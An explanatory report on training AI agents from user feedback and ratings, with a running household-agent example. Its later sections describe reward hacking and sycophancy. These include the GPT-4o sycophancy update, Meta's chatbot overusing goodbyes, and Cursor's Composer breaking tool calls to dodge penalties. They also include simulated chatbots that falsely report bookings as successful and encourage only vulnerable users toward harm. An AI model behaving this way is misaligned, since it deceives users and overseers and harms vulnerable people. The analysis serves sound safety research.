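Both versions then use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs without using a reward model in the update itself. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula from RLHF but gives each answer this score:

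score(y) = β · log(π(y) / π_start(y))

Here π(y) and π_start(y) are the probabilities of answer y under the trained and starting models. If β is 0.1 and the model has become twice as likely to give the preferred answer and half as likely to give the rejected one, the scores differ by 0.14. That corresponds to only a 53% chance that the user prefers the rewrite, so training keeps raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In RLHI, the model also receives the persona as input, so it can learn to give different users different answers to the same request.

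Jin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Another model then compared its answers with ChatGPT's original ones, taking each user's history into account. Training on user-guided rewrites raised the win rate from 32.5% to 52.0%, and training with user-based rewards raised it to 51.3%. Ten people compared the two trained models with the untrained one and preferred the trained ones 72.6% and 74.0% of the time, respectively.

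Much of this improvement did not depend on what users had written. When the model rewrote its answers without seeing the complaints, the win rate still reached 46.3%. The content of the complaints therefore added 5.7 points to a gain of 13.8.

*Self-distillation* from user replies, which Kleine Buening and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, needs no rewritten answer. As described earlier, it learns from how the user's next message changes each word's probability. The credit for a word is

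credit = log(P(word, given the conversation and the reply) / P(word, given the conversation))

Suppose the agent writes "Added two litres of whole milk" and the parent replies, "We drink oat milk now." The reply lowers the probability of "whole" from 0.60 to 0.02, which gives that word a credit of −3.4. If the probability of "two" stays at 0.50, its credit is zero. Training therefore discourages "whole" without affecting "two". Replies that change the subject usually produce credits close to zero, so the model learns little from them.

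The method's gains vary with the model and the data. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 but lost 1.2 points on hard maths and coding prompts. The 8-billion-parameter model's gain, described earlier, came from WildFeedback's conversations. With a random sample of WildChat instead, the gain was about half as large, at 1.4 points.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also trained a model for a single simulated user who liked short, casual answers. After 50 exchanges, the judge preferred its answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time. The same language model played both the user and the judge, so a real person might be harder to satisfy. A family that answered one question a week would take almost a year to provide 50 replies.

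### When comments are too noisy to help

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that using people's comments can make a model worse. For conversations in which users had complained, they asked GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than those that gave the original answers, to write better answers. It saw only the request in one condition and both the request and the complaint in the other. They then trained two smaller models on the new answers, using conversations from two datasets.

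Models trained on answers written with the complaints scored higher than models trained on answers written without them in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written by people for testing. They scored lower in all four comparisons on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests from real users. For example, Vicuna-7B scored 26.0 on WildBench before this training, 28.0 after training on answers written without the WildChat complaints, and 23.4 after training on answers written with them.

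Liu and colleagues suggest that complaints teach a model to infer what users left unsaid, which helps with vague questions but can make it worse at following detailed instructions. In conversations the researchers had labelled themselves, their automatic feedback detector found only 36% of the user replies containing feedback, and 39% of the replies it flagged contained none. Even a correctly detected complaint may be about an answer from several turns earlier.

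Training on praise can also be harmful. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users were trying to get the model to break its safety rules and praised it when it did. A developer who rewarded answers just because users praised them would train the model to comply with such requests.

RLHI's results also show how much filtering matters. When Jin and colleagues left out the quality filters, user-guided rewrites improved the model by only 2.5 points on their user-based test, compared with 23.4 with filtering. The drawback is that a reward model's scores determine which complaints count. The filter might discard a rewrite that warns about a particular airport because the reward model has no record of the family's missed connection there.

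Whether comments help probably depends on what information they add. GPT-4o-mini could often improve an old answer from the request alone, so a complaint that the answer was too vague added little. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that users do supply information that language models miss. The parent's comment about the missed connection may well be an example.

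### Changing a profile instead of the model

Some comments are useful to only one household. If a parent writes that the family has switched to oat milk, training a shared model to buy oat milk would be a mistake. The agent can store the preference as text and read it before the next order.

*MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta et al., 2026) tested this kind of memory over many sessions. After each session, the agent reviews the conversation and updates its memory with what it has learned about the user's preferences. It reads the whole memory at the start of the next session, and a separate step picks out the relevant parts at each turn. This process doesn't change the model's weights.

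The test used 100 simulated users, each with three preferences, such as wanting key points at the end of an answer. Each user worked through 20 problems in each of five subjects, one problem per session. When the agent's help didn't match a preference, the user repeated that preference and made no progress on the problem. This rule makes it easy to see whether memory works but probably exaggerates its benefits, because a real person can usually learn something from a badly formatted answer.

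With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, memory raised the share of problems that users solved from 41.8% to 46.4%. Users had to restate their preferences about twice per session, down from three times. Most of this drop came in the first five sessions.

Memory helps only if the agent writes good notes. A smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, solved 36.2% of problems without memory and 35.2% with it. Mehri and colleagues then trained it to write better notes, rewarding it for covering every preference the user had insisted on and for inventing none. Its success rate rose to 39.6%. This training changed the model's weights, but it taught a general skill rather than one person's preferences.

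Nineteen people also tried agents with and without memory over three sessions. In coding tasks, the median conversation fell from eight turns to six with memory and rose from eight to ten without it. Participants found the agent with memory more personal, but said that restating a preference worked better than relying on what the agent had learned. They followed preferences the researchers had assigned, and the study took about an hour and a half, so it doesn't show whether the notes would stay accurate for six months.

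A written profile can also guide training. Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS), which Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, introduced, uses two models. A summariser reads a person's past conversations and writes a profile. A reward model then reads the profile and predicts which of two answers that person prefers:

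P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A, profile) − r(B, profile))

With a profile of each family, a reward model can predict different choices for different families. An ordinary reward model works without this information, so if half of all families prefer cheap flights and half prefer short ones, it can do no better than predict 50% for each.

The developer trains the two models in turn. The summariser receives a higher reward when its profile helps the reward model predict the person's choice. Suppose the parent chose a long, safe connection. The profile "has asked about flights to Spain" might leave the two scores equal, for a reward of log(0.5), or −0.69. The profile "will pay more to avoid tight connections" might score the safe flight two points higher, for a reward of log(0.88), or −0.13. Nam and colleagues found that without this training, summaries tended to list past topics and miss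 what people wanted.

PLUS made the reward model 11% to 77% more accurate than a standard one, depending on the test. Its profiles also helped GPT-4o, which Nam and colleagues had not trained. GPT-4o's answers with a profile won 72% of comparisons against its answers without one. The data included real conversations from PRISM, a collection covering 1,500 people in 75 countries. People can also read and correct a profile, which is much harder with preferences stored as a list of numbers.

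### Choosing a route

| | Predicted ratings in the reward | Training on comments | Profile or memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| When one report takes effect | After the predictor and the agent train on it | After the next training run | As early as the next session |
| How to undo a mistake | Restore or retrain the model | Restore or retrain the model | Edit or delete the note |
| Main privacy cost | Tracks behaviour, including that of people who never answer | Uses private messages, parts of which the model may memorise | Stores readable personal details |
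| Effect on other people | Yes | Yes, if they share the model | No, if each profile is separate |

Some of these differences depend on the system. Christakopoulou and colleagues' recommender trained on new interactions within 24 hours, while a developer that updates its model every few months would take far longer. A developer could also train a separate model for each household, which would keep one family's reports from affecting the others but cost much more.

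Memory's clearest advantage is that changes to it are easier to undo. If the agent wrongly notes that the family never wants connecting flights, a parent can delete the note. If the same error gets into a shared model, restoring an earlier version also removes everything the model has since learned from other households. Removing one family's influence exactly would usually require retraining the model without that family's data.

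Sharing also has benefits. If 50 families miss connections at the same airport, training on their reports could spare the other 950 the same experience. A separate memory for each family would help only after that family had missed a flight itself. But shared training also lets a few people damage the agent for everyone. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that self-distillation can't by itself distinguish honest feedback from attempts to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour.

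It would be sensible to store tastes in the family's profile and use mistakes that could affect anyone for shared training. For example, the switch to oat milk would go in the profile, while the agent's repeated underestimates of queues at one airport would go in the training data once several families had reported them.

### Working out which action to blame

All these methods have to connect a report to something the agent did. This is the problem of *credit assignment*, working out how much each action contributed to a result. It is fairly easy when someone complains about the last answer in a chat, and much harder when a parent rates a whole week.

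Suppose the agent takes 300 actions in a week, counting searches, comparisons, messages and purchases. It does almost everything well but books a hotel for the wrong weekend. On Sunday, the parent rates the week two out of five instead of the usual four.

If a learning algorithm spread the two-point drop evenly, each action would lose 1/150 of a point, and 99.7% of the penalty would fall on the 299 good actions. A more sophisticated algorithm couldn't do much better with the score alone. Even if each of the five possible ratings corresponded to a different group of actions, about 60 actions would remain as possible causes of the drop.

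| Report | What the learner can infer | What it still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| A score of two out of five | The week was worse than usual | Which of the 300 actions caused this, or whether the agent was responsible at all |
| A free-text reflection: "The hotel was for the wrong weekend" | The problem lies in the few actions behind one booking | Whether the agent misunderstood the request or the family changed its plans |
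| An answer to a follow-up question: "By 'next weekend' we meant the 13th, not the 6th" | The agent misunderstood a phrase before it searched for hotels | Whether other families use the phrase in the same way |

The score could still be useful in a large group. If the agent booked a hotel for the wrong weekend for 50 of 1,000 households, and those 50 gave an average score of 2.5 while the others averaged 4, the developer would see a clear pattern. A single household would have to experience the same mistake repeatedly before its scores showed a pattern, and it would probably cancel the service first.

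The reflection supports a more precise change, such as a note to check hotel dates with the family. The follow-up answer also gives the developer a corrected step to train on, because it shows that the agent should have asked which weekend the parent meant. The hotel search that followed was fine, but without the follow-up answer, training might teach the agent to avoid that hotel website.

RLHI offers some evidence that feedback can improve a model by pointing to a mistake without explaining how to fix it. Jin and colleagues simulated users who commented on 10,000 incorrect maths solutions, with remarks such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". The model's average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8% after it was trained on rewrites based on these comments. The comparison was with the model before training, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from naming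 the step. The comments also relied on labels from people who had checked each step, and a parent who sees only a hotel confirmation can't check the steps behind it.

A satisfaction predictor could help narrow the search. Wang and colleagues had a smaller version of the same problem, with about four observed behaviours for each rated search. They noticed that rewarding only a correct final rating could reinforce bad reasoning, because a model can misread every behaviour and still predict the right rating. They had a stronger model interpret each behaviour several times and kept the majority interpretation among the attempts that reached the user's actual rating. They then removed one behaviour at a time and selected those whose removal changed the predicted rating by at least one point. The model being trained, STaRS, earned extra reward when its interpretations of these influential behaviours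 matched the stronger model's.

The household app could apply the same test to the week's log. If removing the hotel booking raises the predicted rating from two to four, while removing a grocery order changes nothing, the booking is more likely to be the cause of the low rating. But a predictor that matches people's ratings as loosely as STaRS does would often pick the wrong action. The app should therefore use the result only to choose what to ask the parent about, and change the agent only after the parent answers.

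## When the agent learns to earn good ratings instead of doing good work

Asking the parent about a bad booking helps the developer find the mistake. But once the developer uses the answers in training, the agent can improve its score by pleasing the parent instead of booking better trips. This is *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. A common form is *sycophancy*, telling people what pleases them at the expense of what is true or useful. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, traces sycophancy to the ratings. People tend to reward agreement, so the reward model learns to score it highly, and the language model then learns to agree.

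### How much weight approval can carry

Imagine that the parent has found a cheap flight and asks whether 50 minutes is enough to change planes. An honest reply warns that the family might miss the connection, while a flattering one congratulates the parent on a great find. The developer scores each reply for accuracy and usefulness (the main reward) and for how much the parent is likely to approve of it. The honest reply gets 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on approval, and the flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. Training uses a combined score:

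total reward = main reward + w × approval

The two replies score equally when 0.8 + 0.5w = 0.6 + 0.9w, which gives w = 0.5. Above that weight, training favours the flattering reply. Since the main reward has a weight of one, this happens once approval makes up more than a third of the total weight.

The table also shows how often the trained model would flatter the parent if it started out giving each reply half the time. The calculation uses the same KL penalty as before, where a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

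| Weight on approval (w) | Honest reply's total | Flattering reply's total | Flattery after training, β = 0.1 | Flattery after training, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 12% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 31% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 1.15 | 1.23 | 69% | 98% |

Approval can still do harm when its weight is below the tipping point. With β = 0.1, raising that weight from 0 to 0.3 increases flattery from 12% to 31%, even though the honest reply still has the higher total.

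Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out the general case in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They consider requests that reveal a false belief and divide the possible replies into those that endorse the belief and those that don't. In this report's notation, training changes the share of endorsing replies by

p(1 − p) × (M_endorse − M_other) / M_all

Here p is the share of the starting model's replies that endorse the false belief, and each M is the average of e^(r/β) over the corresponding group of those replies, where r is the reward. If the starting model almost never endorses the belief, p(1 − p) is close to zero and training has little to amplify.

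When training optimizes the reward only weakly, sycophancy rises if sycophantic replies score higher on average than honest ones. Stronger training gives more weight to the highest scores, so a few exceptional replies can determine the result. For example, if every honest reply scores 0.8, while nine in ten sycophantic replies score 0.6 and the tenth scores 1.5, sycophantic replies average 0.69. Weak training (β = 10) then reduces their share from 50% to 49.7%. Strong training (β = 0.1) raises it to 99%, although a developer comparing only average scores would expect it to fall, because the model learns to give the sycophantic reply that scores 1.5.

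In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that this changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they considered.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. They included fresher data, changes to how the model used memory, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

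Offline tests generally looked good, and users seemed to like the new model in a small A/B test, which gave different versions to different groups. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. None of the deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. OpenAI decided the positive results from users outweighed the testers' doubts.

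The A/B test was a weak check on this fault. It measured thumbs up and down, choices between pairs of answers, and usage. If flattering answers had earned more approval during training, they would probably earn more in the test too.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. It began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April, which took about 24 hours.

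OpenAI's first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In its longer account, OpenAI was more cautious about the cause and called its explanation an early assessment. The case is good evidence that ordinary tests can miss sycophancy. It doesn't show how much of the problem came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the account doesn't compare the update with a version trained without them.

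### Hearts and goodbyes

Researchers at Meta did make that kind of comparison, using a different reaction, in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart, called a Love reaction. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these reactions. In an approach they call RLUF, they then trained a chatbot using this reward model together with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

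They trained three versions with different weights on the Love reward, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on Love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The version with the highest weight overused closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye each time. Users often add a heart when ending a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Both versions trained on Love reactions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

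About 0.1% of replies receive a heart, so a 28% increase means roughly 280 more hearts per million replies. Replies containing "bye" rose by about 20,800 per million, so most of the extra goodbyes received no heart.

The middle version used "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline and scored 4% lower on helpfulness, though Han and colleagues describe it as free of visible reward hacking because it did not say goodbye repeatedly. As in the flight example, a small weight on approval produced a smaller version of the same problem.

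Before this, the reward model's average score across ten earlier versions of the chatbot had correlated at 0.95 with the rate of Love reactions each version received from real users. None of those versions had been trained directly on the Love reward, so the test showed that the model could predict reactions to ordinary replies, but not that a higher score would still mean a better reply once a chatbot had learned to maximise it. The reward model was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so Han and colleagues considered it useful mainly for tone and style.

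Another team at Meta later reached a stricter conclusion. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict several user reactions, including whether the user would give a thumbs up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. They found these predictions unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, partly because users tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common. Users also skip the thumbs up when the model asks a useful clarifying question and give it to the final answer instead, so the predictor favours long answers over questions. Predictions can also depend too much on whether the user was already happy before the latest reply.

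Nie and colleagues now use the predicted thumbs up and predicted continuation only as additional scores for ranking candidate replies when they choose training examples. Users' reactions still have some influence, but the model can't keep adjusting its behaviour during reinforcement learning to raise these scores.

### Learning from what programmers keep

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a faster loop that Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, uses to train its coding agent, Composer. Cursor puts a version of the model into the product, collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from people's interactions with it, and turns their responses into rewards. It then adjusts the model, tests it for regressions, and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

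The speed keeps the training data close to the current model's behaviour. Jackson and colleagues write that training on older data would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent a dissatisfied follow-up 3.13% less often. The post gives no margins of error for these figures.

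Training also produced two hacks. In the first, Composer learned to deliberately make broken tool calls, such as an invalid request to read a file. Cursor had been discarding examples with broken calls, so Composer never received a negative reward for them. If success earns 1 and failure −1, attempting a task with a 20% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.6, while a discarded example earns 0. Composer could therefore do better by breaking a tool call on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

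The second hack was to ask needless clarifying questions. Cursor based part of the reward on the edits Composer made, so Composer could avoid the risk of a bad edit by asking a question instead. The share of replies with edits would have fallen sharply if Cursor had not noticed the change and adjusted the reward.

How often an agent asks clarifying questions depends heavily on the details of its reward. Cursor's rewards produced too many questions, while Meta's thumbs predictor favoured too few. Either fault would be a problem for the household agent, because a parent doesn't want to approve every carton of milk but does want the agent to ask before it buys a non-refundable ticket.

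Some of these companies' signals are self-reports and others are implicit feedback:

| Signal | Product | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | ChatGPT | Self-report, as an immediate rating |
| Love reaction | Meta AI | Self-report, as an immediate rating |
| Continuing the conversation | Meta's AI characters | Implicit feedback |
| Keeping an edit in the codebase | Cursor | Implicit feedback |
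| Dissatisfied follow-up | Cursor | Self-report in words, if the user states the complaint |

A person who adds a Love reaction is deliberately expressing an opinion, although Han and colleagues call these reactions implicit. Keeping an edit doesn't necessarily express an opinion, because a programmer may keep it without reading it.

Implicit feedback avoids some of the problems with asking for approval, because an agent can't make bad code run by being friendly. But Composer's two hacks exploited the rules for deciding which of its actions counted, so it didn't need to charm anyone. A household app that rewarded its agent whenever the family kept a purchase could have the same problem, because the agent might learn to choose shops that make returns difficult.

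One failed tool call among hundreds barely affects the reward for a whole task, so Cursor has since developed a more direct way to correct individual mistakes. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor inserted a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools. For that turn only, it then trained the model towards the probabilities the model produced with the hint. This is close to self-distillation from user replies, except that the correction comes from Cursor instead of the user.

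### Simulated users who could be manipulated

The most troubling results come from simulations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. Their main model, Llama 3 8B, had already been through safety training. In each round, they trained the model on the conversations that received especially good or bad feedback.

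In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, it often said that the booking had succeeded. In other conversations, it carried on as if nothing had happened or tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

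In another setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use. At first, all the users rewarded encouragement, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users reward encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and behaved appropriately with the rest.

A made-up example shows why training would favour this. Most users rate good advice 0.8 and harmful encouragement 0.2, but the vulnerable 2% rate good advice 0.3 and harmful encouragement 0.9.

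| What the chatbot does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | 0.790 |
| Encourages everyone | 0.214 |
| Encourages only vulnerable users | 0.802 |

Targeting vulnerable users earns the highest average, but only by 0.012. A developer watching the average would see what looked like a small improvement.

Williams and colleagues made the two groups fairly easy to tell apart by writing descriptions implying that vulnerable users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. They also found targeting of vulnerable users when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility. An agent that keeps notes on each family for months would have plenty of other clues.

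Adding safety data did little to prevent this, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from training worked better in some settings. But in the booking task, the filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings and led it to steer people away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test real users, and they call one of their four settings unrealistic. Their evidence shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't establish how often this would happen in a product.

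Later work partly supports this account. The Love experiment and, less conclusively, the GPT-4o update suggest that rewarding a model for real users' approval can make it worse. OpenAI has also found agents hiding failed tool calls, though not in work on user feedback. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the earlier o3 model gave deceptive answers in 61% of tests where its browsing tools did not work.

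Sharma and colleagues found a more reassuring result for models trained on curated preferences. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, which undermine people's judgement, for example by making a moral decision for them. They sampled 32 replies to each prompt from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and chose between them using a preference model (a type of reward model) trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Choosing the highest-scoring replies barely changed the rate of disempowering replies, even though Claude users had given such conversations a thumbs up more often than average.

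This suggests that carefully chosen preference data can avoid some of the bias in raw user ratings. It is weaker evidence about long training runs, because choosing the best of 32 replies optimizes less strongly against a reward model than reinforcement learning does. None of these later studies tested whether a deployed agent singles out a vulnerable minority, so the evidence for that finding still comes from simulations.

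### Whether users expose the hacks

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulated environment just gets a higher score, but people using a real product are trying to get work done and will object. Developers can then treat each attempted hack as a bug report and use it to improve the reward.

The argument is fairly strong for code, because a programmer will usually notice if Composer stops editing files. The GPT-4o update also gives it some support, since OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of completing the rollout, partly through user feedback. But Jackson and colleagues say that monitoring revealed the excess of clarifying questions, and they don't mention complaints about either hack. Both examples show that developers can fix a hack once they find it, but they don't show that developers can rely on users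 to find it.

Users are much less likely to report a fault they like. In one experiment from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Some used a version that endorsed their actions about as often as commercial models do, and others used a less sycophantic one. People who used the sycophantic version rated its responses 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

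Afterward, they were also 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. A developer collecting ratings would have concluded that the sycophantic chatbot was better. Each person had only one conversation, so the experiment can't show whether they would have changed their minds after a month of unresolved arguments.

People can also miss a model that developers have replaced. VentureBeat reported that users complained about GPT-5's coldness within hours of its release in August 2025. According to Fortune (2026), 0.1% of ChatGPT users were still using GPT-4o every day in February 2026, and OpenAI had considered requests for GPT-4o's warmth when developing later models. Warmth differs from sycophancy, and these users were attached to GPT-4o in general, not to the update that OpenAI withdrew. But a developer reading the complaints would struggle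 to tell how many people missed a pleasant tone and how many missed being told they were right.

Users who notice flattery may not report it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who responded by using AI only for practical tasks. If they also stop rating the agent, non-response bias could raise its average rating even though it has not improved.

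The family would soon report the household agent if it kept asking which bread to buy, but they would have no reason to report it if it praised their budgeting and never mentioned a cheaper supermarket.

### Limiting the weight of approval

The simplest remedy is to give approval less weight. Han and colleagues found that trying several weights was an effective way to limit over-optimisation, but no single cap on the weight suits every request. If the honest reply's advantage on the main reward were 0.05 instead of 0.2, with the same gap in approval, the weight above which the other reply scores higher would fall from 0.5 to 0.125.

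Han and colleagues also suggest rewarding Love reactions only when a reply scores highly for helpfulness. In the flight example, a minimum main reward of 0.7 would stop the flattering reply from earning anything for approval, so the honest reply would win at any weight. But the agent could still write a flattering reply that scored exactly 0.7 on the main reward and 0.9 on approval, which would beat the honest reply once w exceeded 0.25. The agent would therefore still have an incentive to sacrifice quality for approval, though the minimum limits how much it can sacrifice.

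Nie and colleagues limit how much each new model changes. They track how often the reward model rates the new version's replies above the old version's, and aim to keep this below 65%. They adopted the limit after their twelfth version won 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations but only 43.7% on internal ones. When they released it, a measure of how much active users engaged with the characters fell by 2.9%.

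The limit comes from a few releases of a product designed to be engaging. It might help the developer of a household app notice that training has gone too far. But the developer would need to check the result against a better measure than engagement, since a family could use the agent more because it kept making mistakes.

Hiding a suspicious feature from the reward model is less reliable. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before scoring them, so the reward model could not favour them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model being trained was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

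### Rewarding honesty separately

Developers can also reward honesty directly. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common in responses to free users and 75% less common in responses to paid users.

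OpenAI trained its reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, on tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, for example because its tools were disabled, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. In a test with broken browsing tools, the model gave deceptive answers 11% of the time, compared with 61% for o3. In coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not overcome, the rate of deception fell from 47% to 17%.

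These are large improvements, and the training targeted the same kind of fault that Williams and colleagues found in their booking agent. But GPT-5 differs from the earlier models in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new rewards. If OpenAI used the same automated grader for the training reward and the sycophancy test, the model could also have learned to satisfy that grader without becoming as honest as its score suggests.

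In the flight example, the developer could add a bonus for warning about the risk. With w = 0.7, any bonus above 0.08 would give the honest reply the higher score. Shapira and colleagues derive a more precise correction, the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making the model more sycophantic. This penalty would not remove any sycophancy the model already had. In the example, it would return flattery to 50%, while a larger bonus for honesty could reduce it further.

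Either correction requires the developer to recognise a false belief. This is easier when a parent mistakenly thinks a flight leaves on Tuesday than when the parent mistakenly thinks a school is wrong for their child.

### Waiting and checking

Delayed ratings help when the consequences lower the ratings for flattery, as they did in the RLHS experiments. If the family has a 70% chance of making its connection, the flattering reply might keep its approval of 0.9 when they make it and drop to 0.2 when they miss it, for an average of 0.69. If the honest reply's approval stayed at 0.5, the tipping point would rise from 0.5 to about 1.05, so the developer could safely give approval about twice as much weight.

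That improvement depends on the family discovering the fault. If the agent flatters a parent about a family argument, the parent may never find out that the advice was bad. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a complete result instead of one edit. For the family's bookings, this would help only if the result showed what the agent had failed to mention.

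A developer can also keep some checks out of training. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing.

A held-out check needs to test for the specific fault in the kind of situation where it occurs. When Williams and colleagues gave their models standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the scores often barely changed after training. For the therapy chatbot that targeted 2% of users, they did not change at all. Some models scored better after additional safety training but were no less harmful. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) similarly found that models' rankings for manipulation in one task did not carry over to others.

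Small random samples can miss targeted behaviour, just as they can miss the household agent's rare mistakes, and a reviewer who finds one bad conversation may dismiss it as isolated. Williams and colleagues suggest carefully inspecting suspicious replies in the kinds of conversation the model saw in training, which contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. The developer could compare what the household agent tells families who accept its suggestions without question with what it tells families who often object.

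## When people's preferences change, and when the agent changes them

In February, a parent tells the household agent to buy the cheapest brand of everything and rates the first order four out of five. In August, the agent is still buying the same brands, but the parent rates an almost identical order two out of five. The developer has to find out why the rating fell.

There are at least four possibilities. The family's circumstances may have changed; the parent may have a better-paid job, for example. The parent may have learned something new, such as how much salt the cheap bread contains. A friend's agent may have raised the parent's expectations, so the parent now gives the same order a lower score. Or the household agent may have changed the parent's mind by cheerfully recommending a more expensive brand in every confirmation message.

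*Preference drift* is change over time in what a person wants from the agent, whatever the cause. *Induced drift* is the part the agent causes. Higher expectations can lower a rating without any drift. For example, the parent may still want the cheapest brand but rate the agent more strictly than before.

### When people use the scale differently

Health researchers call a change in the meaning of someone's answers *response shift*. According to *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, Howard and colleagues coined the term in 1979 to explain a result from a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, yet said in interviews that the programme had helped. Howard and colleagues suggested that the programme had changed the participants' standards for judging dogmatism.

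Their remedy was the *then-test*, in which people rate their earlier selves again after the programme, so that their ratings of past and present use the same standard. *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* gives the example of a patient who rated his pain as eight out of ten before treatment and five afterwards. Looking back, he decided that the eight should have been a six. By his current standard, his pain had fallen by one point instead of three, and the other two points came from the change in standard.

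The household app could run a then-test by showing the parent the February order and asking for a new rating. If the rating drops from four to two, the parent's judgement has changed and the service probably hasn't. But the test can't show why the judgement changed, because the parent now knows about the salt.

*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* describes three kinds of response shift, following a 1999 definition by Sprangers and Schwartz. *Recalibration* is a change in the standard a person uses to choose a rating, such as becoming stricter. *Reprioritisation* is a change in which parts of the question matter most to them, and *reconceptualisation* is a change in what they take the question to mean. A parent who now cares more about taste than price has reprioritised, and a developer should treat that as preference drift, not as a measurement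 error to remove.

Response shift seems to be common in health research, though the evidence comes from studies that set out to look for it. *Response shifting* reviewed 14 such qualitative studies, and the researchers in each study inferred that it had occurred. Patients recalibrated when they compared themselves with their own earlier health or with people in worse health. Parents could likewise recalibrate by comparing their agent with an earlier one or a neighbour's.

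### Telling the causes apart

A rating alone can't separate these explanations, but other evidence can help.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| New circumstances | The change follows a dated event, such as a new job, and similar families without the event don't change | An update to the agent may have arrived in the same month |
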